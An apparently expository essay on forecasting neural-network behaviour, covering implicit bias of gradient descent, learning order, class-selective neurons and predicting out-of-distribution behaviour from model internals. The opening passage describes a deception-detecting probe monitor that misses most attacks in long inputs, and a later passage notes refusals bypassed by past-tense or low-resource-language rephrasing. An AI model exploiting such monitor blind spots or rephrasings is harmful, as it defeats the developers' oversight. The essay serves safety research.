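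A good monitor can make forecasting a model's behaviour less urgent, because a developer who can block dangerous requests as they arrive does not have to predict each one. But the decision to release the model then depends on predicting how often the monitor will fail on inputs unlike its test data. The averaged linear probe raised false alarms on only about 1% of ordinary short requests and caught 86% of short attacks, but it missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs. A developer could not have predicted that failure from the short-input results.

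## Implicit bias: why training settles on one rule among many

In the example with deception and role-play, infinitely many probes fitted the training data perfectly, and the training method alone selected the one with weights (½, ½). Training a whole network raises the same problem with millions or billions of weights. According to the argument against post-hoc forecasting, the regularities that make a model predictable come from the implicit bias of its training, and analysis of the finished model does not reveal that bias. A model with two weights is enough to test much of this argument.

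### One training example, several answers

Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the only training example is the input $x=(1,2)$ with the correct output 5. Any weights with $w_1+2w_2=5$ fit it perfectly. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size $\eta$, updates the weights as follows:

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,(5-w\cdot x)\,x$$

The bracket is a single number, so every change to the weights is a multiple of (1, 2). With $\eta=0.1$ and starting weights of zero, the error is 5 and the first step adds 0.5 × (1, 2). The weights become (0.5, 1), which predict 2.5. Each further step halves the error, and the weights approach (1, 2).

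A second run starts from (4, −2). These weights also predict 0, because 4 − 4 = 0, so the steps are the same as in the first run. The weights move to (4.5, −1), then (4.75, −0.5), and approach (5, 0). The two runs have the same training error at every step, and both end with a perfect fit. But for the new input (1, 0), the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 5.

This happens because training never moves the weights along the direction (2, −1), which is at right angles to the data. The product $w\cdot(2,-1)$ stays at 0 in the run from zero and at 10 in the run from (4, −2). Since (1, 0) = 0.2 × (1, 2) + 0.4 × (2, −1), the prediction for it is

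$$0.2\times 5+0.4\times\bigl(w\cdot(2,-1)\bigr)$$

This is 1 + 0 for one model and 1 + 4 for the other, where the 1 comes from the training data and the 0 or 4 comes from the starting weights. More training examples such as (2, 4) or (3, 6) would change nothing, because they lie in the same direction as (1, 2).

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that, for any linear model with squared error, gradient descent reaches the perfect fit closest to its starting weights. If those weights are all zero, this is the perfect fit with the smallest weights.

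The result of training also depends on how the weights are expressed. Vardi describes a model in which each weight is a difference of two squares, $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$, and training adjusts $u$ and $v$. This model can represent the same linear functions, and it also begins with $w=0$ if every $u$ and $v$ starts at the same value. When that value is very close to zero, however, training approaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In the example, this fit is (0, 2.5), with a sum of 2.5 compared with 3 for (1, 2), and it predicts 0 for the input (1, 0). A developer could therefore get a prediction of 0, 1 or 5 for that input from models that fit the same training data equally well.

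### The widest margin

For classification, the best-known result comes from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They studied logistic regression without any penalty on the weights, on data that some linear classifier can separate perfectly. If each input is multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, a correct classification means that $w\cdot x_n$ is positive, and the loss is

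$$\sum_n\log\bigl(1+e^{-w\cdot x_n}\bigr)$$

Once the weights classify every example correctly, doubling them always lowers the loss. No finite weights minimise it, so training makes the weights larger and larger. A classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of its weights, though, and Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction settles down. After $t$ steps,

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\lVert w\rVert^2\ \text{ subject to }\ w\cdot x_n\ge 1\text{ for all }n$$

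Here $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin solution, as in the probe example, and $\rho(t)$ grows so slowly that its effect on the direction of the weights vanishes. Training leads to a wide margin even though the loss contains no term for it.

This happens because each example pushes the weights in its own direction with a strength of about $e^{-w\cdot x_n}$, which falls exponentially as the example's score, $w\cdot x_n$, rises. An example with a score of 10 pushes about 22,000 times as hard as one with a score of 20. Late in training, almost all the movement therefore comes from the examples closest to the boundary, which define the widest gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* compares this to regression, where choosing the smallest weights similarly picks out one solution among infinitely many.

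Unlike in regression, the starting weights don't affect the final direction. But training approaches that direction very slowly. For almost all datasets, the remaining distance after $t$ steps shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss shrinks much faster, like $1/t$, so the loss curve can look flat while the boundary is still moving. The result also depends on the algorithm. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias, and developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant.

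Much less is certain for deep networks. Vardi's survey covers proofs for "homogeneous" networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. If gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches a low enough loss on such a network, the weights approach a direction that satisfies the necessary conditions for a maximum margin. That direction may not maximise the margin, even compared with nearby directions. The margin is also defined in the space of weights, which leaves open what it implies for the function the network computes.

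Networks with connections that skip layers are generally not homogeneous, and Vardi describes their implicit bias as poorly understood. Transformers have such connections in every layer. For regression, even a single ReLU neuron has no non-trivial function of its weights that training always minimises. These theorems show that implicit bias exists and can sometimes be described exactly, but they don't identify the rule that a language model will learn.

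### Simple statistics first

Experiments on larger networks have focused on the order in which the networks learn. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) conjectured that classifiers first use the simplest statistics of their inputs and only later more complicated ones. For photographs, the simplest statistics are averages, such as the average brightness of each pixel in pictures of ships. Next come covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and then higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at once.

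Refinetti and colleagues derived this order for a single neuron trained on artificial data, then looked for it in image classifiers. They made an artificial copy of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The copy preserved only the averages and covariances of each class. For about the first 50 steps, a network training on the copy was as accurate on real photographs as one training on the real ones. With two more realistic copies, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

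Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They edited images of one class, such as aeroplanes, to have the averages and covariances of another, such as trucks. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the new class, whereas a network that ignored the edits would do so less than 10% of the time. This sensitivity faded later in training.

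In text, the equivalent statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer sequences, known as n-grams. Belrose and colleagues proved the equivalence and then tested the Pythia language models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated nonsense text that matched real text only in its frequencies of single tokens or of pairs. The models became good at predicting this text within the first few hundred training steps, then got worse as they learned more about real language. Larger models later improved again, apparently because they had learned to infer a text's statistics from the context. Training from different random starts made very little difference.

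The pattern also appears in models that aren't transformers. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed 1,418 training snapshots of transformers and two other kinds of language model, Mamba and RWKV. All the models moved from matching single-word frequencies to matching longer and longer n-grams. When the three kinds of model saw the same text in the same order, their word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports a similar progression in models that generate images, with proofs for simplified versions.

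For large models, the order of learning has been observed repeatedly but not proven. Knowing the order also isn't enough to predict what a model will have learned by the end, since training continues past the simple statistics whenever more complicated ones reduce the error. The order probably matters most where a simple rule already fits all the training data, because little error then remains to push the weights towards another rule.

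Even there, a forecaster has to know what counts as simple. Biderman and colleagues distinguish this bias from "spectral bias", a tendency to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, and say that neither is a straightforward generalisation of the other. They also suggest that the real bias could be towards patterns that occur disproportionately often in the data. In the parentheses task, a general preference for simplicity would suggest counting over nesting, but a forecaster would still have to show that counting is simpler for that architecture and training procedure.

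### Neurons that looked like an explanation

Saphra's essay in The Gradient warns that people who study only the finished network tend to invent a purpose for whatever they find there. For example, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure often have similar activations. This could be because the language model represents grammar, or because such words tend to occur together. "Football match" is a common phrase, whereas "uncle" and "football" are only loosely linked in "My uncle drove me to a football match". The finished model is compatible with either explanation. Saphra finds the grammatical one more convincing for some models because they learn short phrases early, and then learn long-distance relationships more easily when they can build them out of those phrases.

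Her best-developed example, which Biderman and colleagues also use, is the class-selective neurons in image classifiers. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured selectivity with an index:

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

The index is the difference between a neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most and its average for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that responds only to cats.

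A classifier can be just as accurate when its neurons are less selective, even though neurons such as cat detectors seem to explain how it works. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding the index to the training objective to discourage or encourage selectivity as the network learned. In an 18-layer network, mild discouragement lowered the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In a different network trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse. They also checked that the cat detectors had not just moved from single neurons to combinations of neurons.

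This did not explain why networks develop these neurons at all. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked them while training a 50-layer classifier. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training set), then fell over the next few epochs in the early and intermediate layers. Removing the selective neurons from those layers did more damage early in training than later.

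Ranadive and colleagues then strongly suppressed selectivity in the same layers, starting at different points in training. Suppressing it from the beginning significantly reduced the network's accuracy, but suppressing it from the second epoch or later had almost no effect. The selective neurons were useful for a short time at the start, and those that remain in the finished network are mostly left over from that period. The researchers suspect that these neurons serve as a crude shortcut while the network is still close to linear, but they don't know how the shortcut helps later learning.

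Suppression from the start helped one network and harmed another, probably in large part because the strength of the suppression differed. When Ranadive and colleagues tried the level that worked best for Leavitt and Morcos, it made little difference no matter when they started it. The networks and datasets also differed. Biderman and colleagues write that selective neurons "damage model performance", which is too general, because the improvement appeared in only one of the networks. The last layers are also an exception, since they stay selective throughout training and removing their selective neurons harms the network more than removing random ones.

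The example is strong evidence that examining a finished network doesn't show why it has a feature, but weaker evidence about prediction. In the finished 50-layer network, removing selective neurons from the early and intermediate layers did less harm than removing random neurons, so an ordinary post-hoc test suggested that the selective neurons weren't essential. The training history explained why these neurons were there, but an analyst who ran that test would not have needed the history to avoid relying on them.

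In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra questioned this kind of test by describing a neuron whose removal makes a model worse at French. The neuron may have no particular role in French but interact so strongly with the rest of the network that removing it disrupts many things. Leavitt and Morcos point out that redundancy causes the opposite error, making an important function look unimportant, as it can when researchers remove a probe's direction.

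### Does a forecaster need the history?

The regression example illustrates the objection that the finished weights already determine everything a model will do. Someone who sees the weights (5, 0) can predict an output of 5 for the input (1, 0) without knowing where training began. They couldn't work out the starting point from the weights anyway, since training from (6, 2) would also lead to (5, 0).

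Knowing the training procedure may also not be enough to predict a particular model's output. Suppose a forecaster knows that the two starting weights were random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but hasn't seen the finished model. The prediction for (1, 0) then has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.9, so 0 and 2 are both quite plausible. If the starting weights instead have a standard deviation of 0.01, every run predicts almost exactly 1. A forecaster can therefore learn less from the procedure when chance has more effect on the result, and inspecting the finished weights removes that uncertainty.

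These objections are correct for any model whose weights an analyst can turn into a rule. Nobody can do this reliably for a large network, so the analyst has to choose among hypotheses that fit the available evidence, and knowing how the network was trained can exclude some of them. For example, the step size $\eta$ limits how sharply curved a minimum training can settle at. At a small distance $w$ from a minimum along one direction, the loss is approximately $\tfrac12 a w^2$, where $a$ is the curvature, and each step of gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta a$. If $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$, every step overshoots by more than the last. With a step size of 0.1, training therefore cannot settle at a minimum where the curvature is above 20.

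Vardi cites work that connects this to the learned function. For ReLU networks with a single input, a large step size favours functions whose second derivative has a limited total size, with some regions weighted more than others. This sort of information is useful to a forecaster because the forecast in the earlier polynomial example depended on a limit on the second derivative that had to come from somewhere else. Knowing how a model was trained can sometimes help to supply such a limit. However, this result limits the total, not the value at every point, and real models have far more than one input.

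Another way to use the training history is to compare many runs. If a structure and a behaviour vary together across networks that differ only in their random starts, the link is less likely to be an accident of one network. Li and colleagues used this approach with 270 networks trained on the parentheses task. If the neurons in a mechanism instead differ from run to run, Biderman and colleagues argue that the explanation should be at a more general level.

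Snapshots from training can settle questions that even many finished models leave open. Saphra's colleagues found that text classifiers with different random starts fell into distinct clusters, and that a model's cluster predicted how it would generalise. The finished models alone could not rule out that one cluster merely contained slower models that would later join the other. The team examined earlier snapshots and found that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

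A developer of a frontier model can't easily follow this advice, because training even one is extremely expensive. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that researchers rarely get intermediate snapshots of large proprietary models, and even more rarely get to compare several training runs. The developer has the snapshots but usually only one full-scale run. It can do the repeated runs on smaller models instead, provided that the properties being studied don't change with scale.

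The premise is therefore partly right. Implicit bias is one source of a model's regularities, along with the data and chance, and analysts generally can't identify it from the finished weights. This hinders post-hoc forecasting only where they can't identify the regularity itself from the weights either, as is currently true of most behaviour of large models.

Biderman and colleagues would consider this test too narrow. To produce better models, they want developers to be able to make forecasts before training ends, redirect training that is going wrong and, harder still, design training that reliably produces a chosen property. They contrast this with OpenAI's handling of the image generator DALL-E 2, which mostly drew white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to the requests, which changed the pictures but not the model's tendency.

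Repairs of this kind also matter for forecasting, because it is hard to tell from them where the tendency will reappear. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to refuse dangerous requests complied when users rephrased the same requests in the past tense or in a language with little training data. They accept that developers often need quick repairs and can't wait for a theory.

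### What watching training adds

In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra describes a connection that a comparison of finished models did not reveal. Some attention heads in language models such as BERT specialise in grammar, for instance by attending from a verb to its subject. If this specialisation helps a model handle grammar, models with more of it should do better on grammatical tests. But the two were not significantly correlated across 25 finished models trained from different random starts.

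When Saphra and her colleagues then retrained BERT, the specialised heads appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and the model's grammar improved sharply straight afterwards. When the researchers encouraged the heads to form sooner, the improvement also came sooner. When they suppressed the heads, the model remained poor at grammar throughout training. The finished models may have differed too little in how specialised their heads were for a correlation with grammar to show.

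This is good evidence that learning grammar depends on the heads. It doesn't show that a finished model still uses them, because the selective neurons in image classifiers were also necessary early on but dispensable later. Saphra also cites an earlier post-hoc experiment that supports continued use, since removing the grammatical heads from a trained model did more damage than removing others. She doubts that such experiments are conclusive alone, for the same reason as in the French example. A forecaster would want both kinds of evidence, because one concerns what the model needs in order to learn and the other concerns what it uses once trained.

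Induction heads are the most thoroughly studied case. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Priya Raman" and later reaches "Priya" again, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Priya" and raises the probability of "Raman". This usually takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the one before it, and the induction head then attends to a token marked "Priya".

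Biderman and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads form abruptly early in training, at the same time as a jump in the model's ability to use earlier parts of a text. Because this timing is only a correlation, Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to build, letting a head directly compare the current token with the one before each earlier position. The jump then came earlier in models with two or more layers, and it appeared even in one-layer models, which normally show none. Biderman and colleagues cite later findings that models can lose the ability to learn from context as training continues, and that they rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it. An auditor who knew only that a model contained induction heads could therefore overestimate their role.

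Researchers would like a way to notice such transitions without knowing in advance what to look for. One candidate, which Barez and colleagues include among the mathematical foundations of the field, is the local learning coefficient. It measures how much freedom the weights have near a solution. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

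$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If the loss is $a^2+b^2$ for two weights $a$ and $b$, the region is a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is just $a^2$, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. A lower value means that more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unaffected, and in this sense the solution is simpler. A sudden change in an estimate of $\lambda$ during training can indicate that the network is reorganising itself, even if the loss curve looks smooth.

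The coefficient can't always distinguish solutions that differ in ways that matter. In the regression example, moving the weights along (2, −1) doesn't change the loss, so $\lambda$ is ½ at both (1, 2) and (5, 0), although these weights give very different answers for the input (1, 0). The coefficient may help researchers decide which snapshots to examine, but they still have to examine them to find out what has changed.

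Most evidence that such signals give early warning is also retrospective. Researchers knew which ability had appeared and when, then looked for something that had changed first. This makes it easy to find a measure that moved at the right time and to overlook false alarms. To forecast grammar or misalignment, researchers have to choose the signal beforehand and state what will follow.

Work on memorisation comes closer to this standard. Biderman and an earlier group of colleagues predicted, before running their experiments, that language models would be more likely to memorise text seen late in training. The first results showed no effect of training order, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Predicting which passages a large model will memorise remains an open problem.

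### Learning mechanics

Despite the gaps in the theorems, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a scientific account of training, which they call "learning mechanics", is already emerging. Part of their case is that researchers can know the architecture, data, objective and update rule exactly, and can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is that so many parts interact. Their evidence includes simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, simple empirical laws such as those relating a model's size to its error, and behaviour that recurs across very different systems, such as the order in which language models learn n-grams.

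They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two fields to support each other. Interpretability researchers could use a theory of training to predict which structures to expect and which ones probably came about by accident. Theorists could use interpretability to find structures that need explaining, and to check whether a predicted stage of learning has a counterpart inside the network. Work on n-grams has already combined the two approaches to some extent. Others had observed that language models go through an early stage of predicting from pairs of words. Biderman and colleagues report that Chang and Bergen then found a subnetwork that makes such predictions and forms early in training.

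Simon and colleagues want this theory to predict average behaviour and coarse statistics accurately, but they don't expect it to describe every detail of a network. Error rates and the order of learning fall within that scope. A rare dangerous response from one particular model may not, for the same reason that a coarse description of a finished network can miss it. Predicting that response will still require examining the finished model.

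## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data from a model's internals

Researchers can test the case against post-hoc forecasting directly by examining a finished model on familiar inputs only, predicting what it will do on unfamiliar ones, and checking the predictions. Two teams have done this with some success, but they disagree about which internal features to use. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that the best predictors are the internal states that produce a model's answers. Li and colleagues predicted behaviour from attention patterns that often do not produce it and sometimes work against it.

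### Two rules and 270 classifiers

Li and colleagues used the parentheses task. For a string of $n$ parentheses, let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols. The counting rule makes a string true if

$$o(n)=c(n)$$

and the nesting rule also requires

$$o(j)\ge c(j)\quad\text{for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n$$

The string `())(` meets the first condition but fails the second at $j=3$, where $o(3)=1$ and $c(3)=2$. The unfamiliar test set contained 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree in this way. The researchers scored answers by the nesting rule, so a model that applies it perfectly gets 100% and one that only counts gets 0%.

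The experiment used 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three levels of weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights during training), including none. Each of these 18 combinations had 15 models, trained from five random starts with three orderings of the training data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

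The models' answers on the unfamiliar strings formed three clusters. One followed the counting rule and another mostly followed the nesting rule. The third followed the rule that a string is true if it begins with an opening parenthesis, which the researchers had not designed into the task.

Li and colleagues conclude that models follow one rule or another, with little in between, but the scores are more mixed. Sixty-six models followed the counting rule perfectly, but only three followed the nesting rule perfectly and only 28 scored 90% or more. Three-layer models varied widely. For many of these models, we can only forecast which rule the model leans towards.

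The results also support the doubt that a general preference for simplicity can predict which rule a model learns. Weight decay, which is supposed to favour simple solutions, pushed models with one or three layers towards counting and models with two layers towards nesting.

### A leftover rule that appears only on new data

The first-symbol rule gives the right answer for every true string in the training data, because a properly nested string must start with an opening parenthesis. But it is wrong for about half of the false strings, so a model that used it on familiar data could not reach 99% accuracy. The models in the third cluster must therefore use another method on familiar strings and the first-symbol rule only on unfamiliar ones.

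All 18 of these models had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned the crude first-symbol rule early in training and later learned to override it on the training data, but that nothing removed it. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had earlier appeared to follow this rule, and no one-layer model trained with weight decay still followed it at the end. This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers could check individual answers at only five points in training, and they did not isolate the part of the network responsible.

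The selective neurons in image classifiers were also left over from early training, but they were mostly harmless. Here the leftover determines the answer on a whole class of unfamiliar inputs. It has no detectable effect on familiar ones, so a developer who tested one of these models only on familiar strings would have no reason to suspect it was there.

### Attention heads that predict the rule

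To forecast which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention on familiar strings. Each model gives its answer at a marker after the last parenthesis, so they recorded how much attention each head pays from that marker to every position $j$, written $a(j)$. A position is a violation if $o(j)<c(j)$, meaning that closing parentheses are ahead at that point. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold $t$ separates the two kinds of position:

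$$a(j)\ge t\quad\text{if and only if}\quad o(j)<c(j)$$

A head also counts if it does the reverse and gives more attention to every position that is not a violation. In the string `()))`, the third and fourth positions are violations. A head that gives each of them 0.4 of its attention and each of the first two 0.05 tracks violations, with $t=0.1$. If a head does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position, the researchers call it a hierarchical head.

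A model with such a head does not have to follow the nesting rule. The familiar strings used to find the head are all properly nested, so they contain no violations and are false under both rules. A model that only counts would also classify them correctly. The forecast relies on the intuition that a network is more likely to apply the nesting rule if its attention reflects nesting.

The intuition was largely right. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the unfamiliar strings. Only 68% of the models that scored above 50% had such a head, so some models lean towards nesting without one. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned to nest.

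These percentages come from the same models in which the researchers studied the heads. They also tested predictions on held-out models, using AUROC to measure how well each method separated the nesting cluster from the rest:

| Information used | Random held-out models | Held-out combinations of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
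| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A forecaster who has seen other models trained with the same settings predicts best without using the internals. When the combination of settings is new, the settings are almost useless, but the internals still help. A developer with a new kind of model is closer to the second case.

The statistics in the middle row include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. None of them refers to nesting, yet a standard classifier trained on them predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. The internals clearly contain information about behaviour on new data, but a person's interpretation of them added no accuracy here. The interpretation still has an advantage, because someone could have proposed it without knowing how any model behaves on unfamiliar strings, whereas the classifier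 had to learn from models whose behaviour was already known.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gives the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." A model that moves the main clause's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while a model that moves the first auxiliary produces a question starting with "Doesn't".

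They looked for heads in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% favoured the main auxiliary on unfamiliar sentences, and these models made up 85% of all those that favoured it. Those figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models favoured the main auxiliary, so always guessing "main auxiliary" would be right about 67% of the time. Using the heads to predict raises this to about 72%. The AUROC on held-out models was 0.76, which is useful but well below what a reliable forecast for any one model would need.

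### Disabling the heads

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict by forcing every head in the parentheses models to spread its attention equally over all earlier symbols. If the models use hierarchical heads to nest, this should make them nest less.

Whether the heads supported the nesting rule depended on their type. Violation-detecting heads always put more attention on violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last symbol of the string is a violation, and otherwise put more attention on the remaining positions. Among models with a hierarchical head on familiar data, 81% had only the sign-matching type and 9% only the violation-detecting type. Both types were about equally good predictors that a model would follow the nesting rule. But when the researchers flattened the attention, models with violation-detecting heads followed the rule less, and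 models with sign-matching heads followed it more. The more common type, sign-matching, therefore suppressed the rule that it predicted. Disabling one head at a time, or replacing each attention pattern with its average, led to the same conclusion.

However, the researchers sorted heads for this comparison by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings changed type, consistently favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, disabling either type tended to reduce nesting. The reversal therefore applies to heads that an analyst could identify only after seeing the new data.

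More importantly for auditing, the tests on familiar data revealed little. Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed many models' answers on unfamiliar strings. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup circuits that can take over on familiar data but fail on new data. If so, an auditor who disables a part and sees no change on the usual tests has little evidence that the part is unimportant.

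Disabling the heads that predicted the question-forming models' behaviour changed the models' average preference for the main auxiliary by less than one percentage point, and all 59 models kept perfect scores on familiar sentences. These heads seem to be a sign of the rule without supporting or suppressing it.

### Predicting one model's mistakes

Huang and colleagues tried to predict which answers a language model would get wrong, working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They began with a simple hypothesis about how the model solves a task. When the task is to name the country a city is in, the hypothesis is that the model converts the city into an internal "country" variable and then uses it to produce the answer.

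To find the variable, they used interchange interventions, which copy part of the model's internal state from one input (the source) to another (the base). Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations for the base and the source at some position, and let $P$ be a matrix that keeps only the part of an activation that lies within a chosen set of directions. The new activation is

$$h'=(I-P)\,h_b+P\,h_s$$

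If $h_b=(3,1)$, $h_s=(-2,5)$ and $P$ keeps only the first number, then $h'=(-2,1)$. A search procedure adjusts $P$ until copying the part that $P$ keeps reliably changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts. In the example, copying the country variable from a prompt about Kyoto into a prompt about Lima should change the answer from "Peru" to "Japan".

Counterfactual simulation uses the same operation to judge a new answer. Suppose the model says that Kyoto is in Japan, in response to an unusual prompt. The method copies the country variable from this run into $k$ other prompts that the model is known to have answered correctly. The score is the share of these prompts in which the answer becomes the one the hypothesis predicts:

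$$\text{score}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\bigl[\text{answer}_i=\text{predicted answer}_i\bigr]$$

If nine of ten answers change to "Japan", the score is 0.9. A low score indicates that the model did not reach its answer through the usual variable, so the answer is more likely to be wrong.

Value probing takes less compute because it needs no extra runs with copied activations. It uses examples that the model answered correctly to train a linear probe to read the variable's value, such as the country, from the model's activations. For a new prompt, the score is the probability the probe gives to the most likely value, so an activation between "Japan" and "China" gets a low score. Unlike the probes that detect deception, this one is trained without examples of the failure it is meant to predict.

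The team tested five tasks: deciding whether a price falls within a range, finding the name that is not repeated in a sentence, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and obeying an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. They altered the prompts in ways that should not affect the right answer, choosing changes that made the model less accurate. The comparison methods were the model's own confidence and ordinary probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. Some of these probes used "background" activations, which play no part in the hypothesised mechanism, and others used activations at the last token of the prompt. Half the answers in each test were wrong.

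The table gives one altered version of each task. Each cell lists the AUROC on familiar prompts, then the AUROC on altered ones.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe, background | Probe, last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency symbol | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.595 → 0.556 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Unrepeated name, names in Chinese | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.737 → 0.541 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
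| City's country, examples from one country | 0.796 → 0.693 | 0.859 → 0.837 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.908 → 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, distracting option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.762 → 0.698 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.721 → 0.660 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

On familiar prompts, a probe on the last token often did as well as counterfactual simulation, so a developer who tested only on those prompts would have had no reason to prefer the more complex method. On altered prompts, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten tests. Value probing was less consistent and usually did worse.

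Counterfactual simulation differs from the probes in method as well as in the activations it uses, so its lead alone does not prove that causal activations matter. A comparison with the method fixed shows that part of the advantage comes from choosing activations that the model uses. The ordinary probe for right and wrong answers averaged 0.78 over the ten altered tests when applied to the causal variables, against 0.68 for background activations.

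However, Huang and colleagues found that some states in early layers causally controlled the model's answers almost perfectly but were poor predictors of its mistakes. They suggest that the model computes these states correctly even when its answer is wrong, just as a person can read a sum correctly and still add it up wrongly.

### Whether the results conflict

Huang and colleagues write that only features a model uses to make its predictions can reliably indicate its behaviour. That general claim is hard to reconcile with the question-forming models, in which disabling the predictive heads made no difference. It may well hold for predicting one model's mistakes, though, because the team that studied the question-forming models was answering a different question.

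Li and colleagues compared many models and asked which rule each had learned. A head is useful for answering this if the training runs that produce it also tend to produce the rule, even if the head doesn't help carry out the rule. They mention a similar case in genetics, where studies have linked red hair to a person's response to painkillers, although the hair does not cause the response.

Huang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the input, so a predictive signal has to vary with the model's success from one prompt to the next. An activation that does not affect the answer may happen to correlate with success on familiar prompts, but there is less reason to expect that correlation to hold when the currency symbol or language changes.

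The experiments don't show how the approaches would compare on the same models. Li and colleagues flattened attention, which damages whatever a head does, whereas Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, which copy a specific value from one run to another. An interchange intervention might have found variables in the parentheses models that predict the rule better than any attention pattern. It might also have missed the heads, since most of the damage from flattening attention appeared only on unfamiliar strings.

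Both teams judge explanations by whether they predict behaviour on new inputs. Biderman and colleagues add that an interpretation of a real mechanism should predict behaviour under controlled changes that preserve the mechanism and break competing shortcuts. However, an interpretation can predict such behaviour without having found the mechanism, as the question-forming models show.

An accurate prediction may be all a developer needs to decide whether to release a model. Li and colleagues defend prediction as an aim by appealing to instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are tools for predicting observations and need not describe hidden reality. But a purely predictive indicator does not show a developer how to change the behaviour, and encouraging sign-matching heads in the hope of more nesting could backfire. The indicator also depends on how the models were trained. If a new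 training method produces the same rule without the heads, or the heads without the rule, the prediction fails and nothing in the model reveals the failure.

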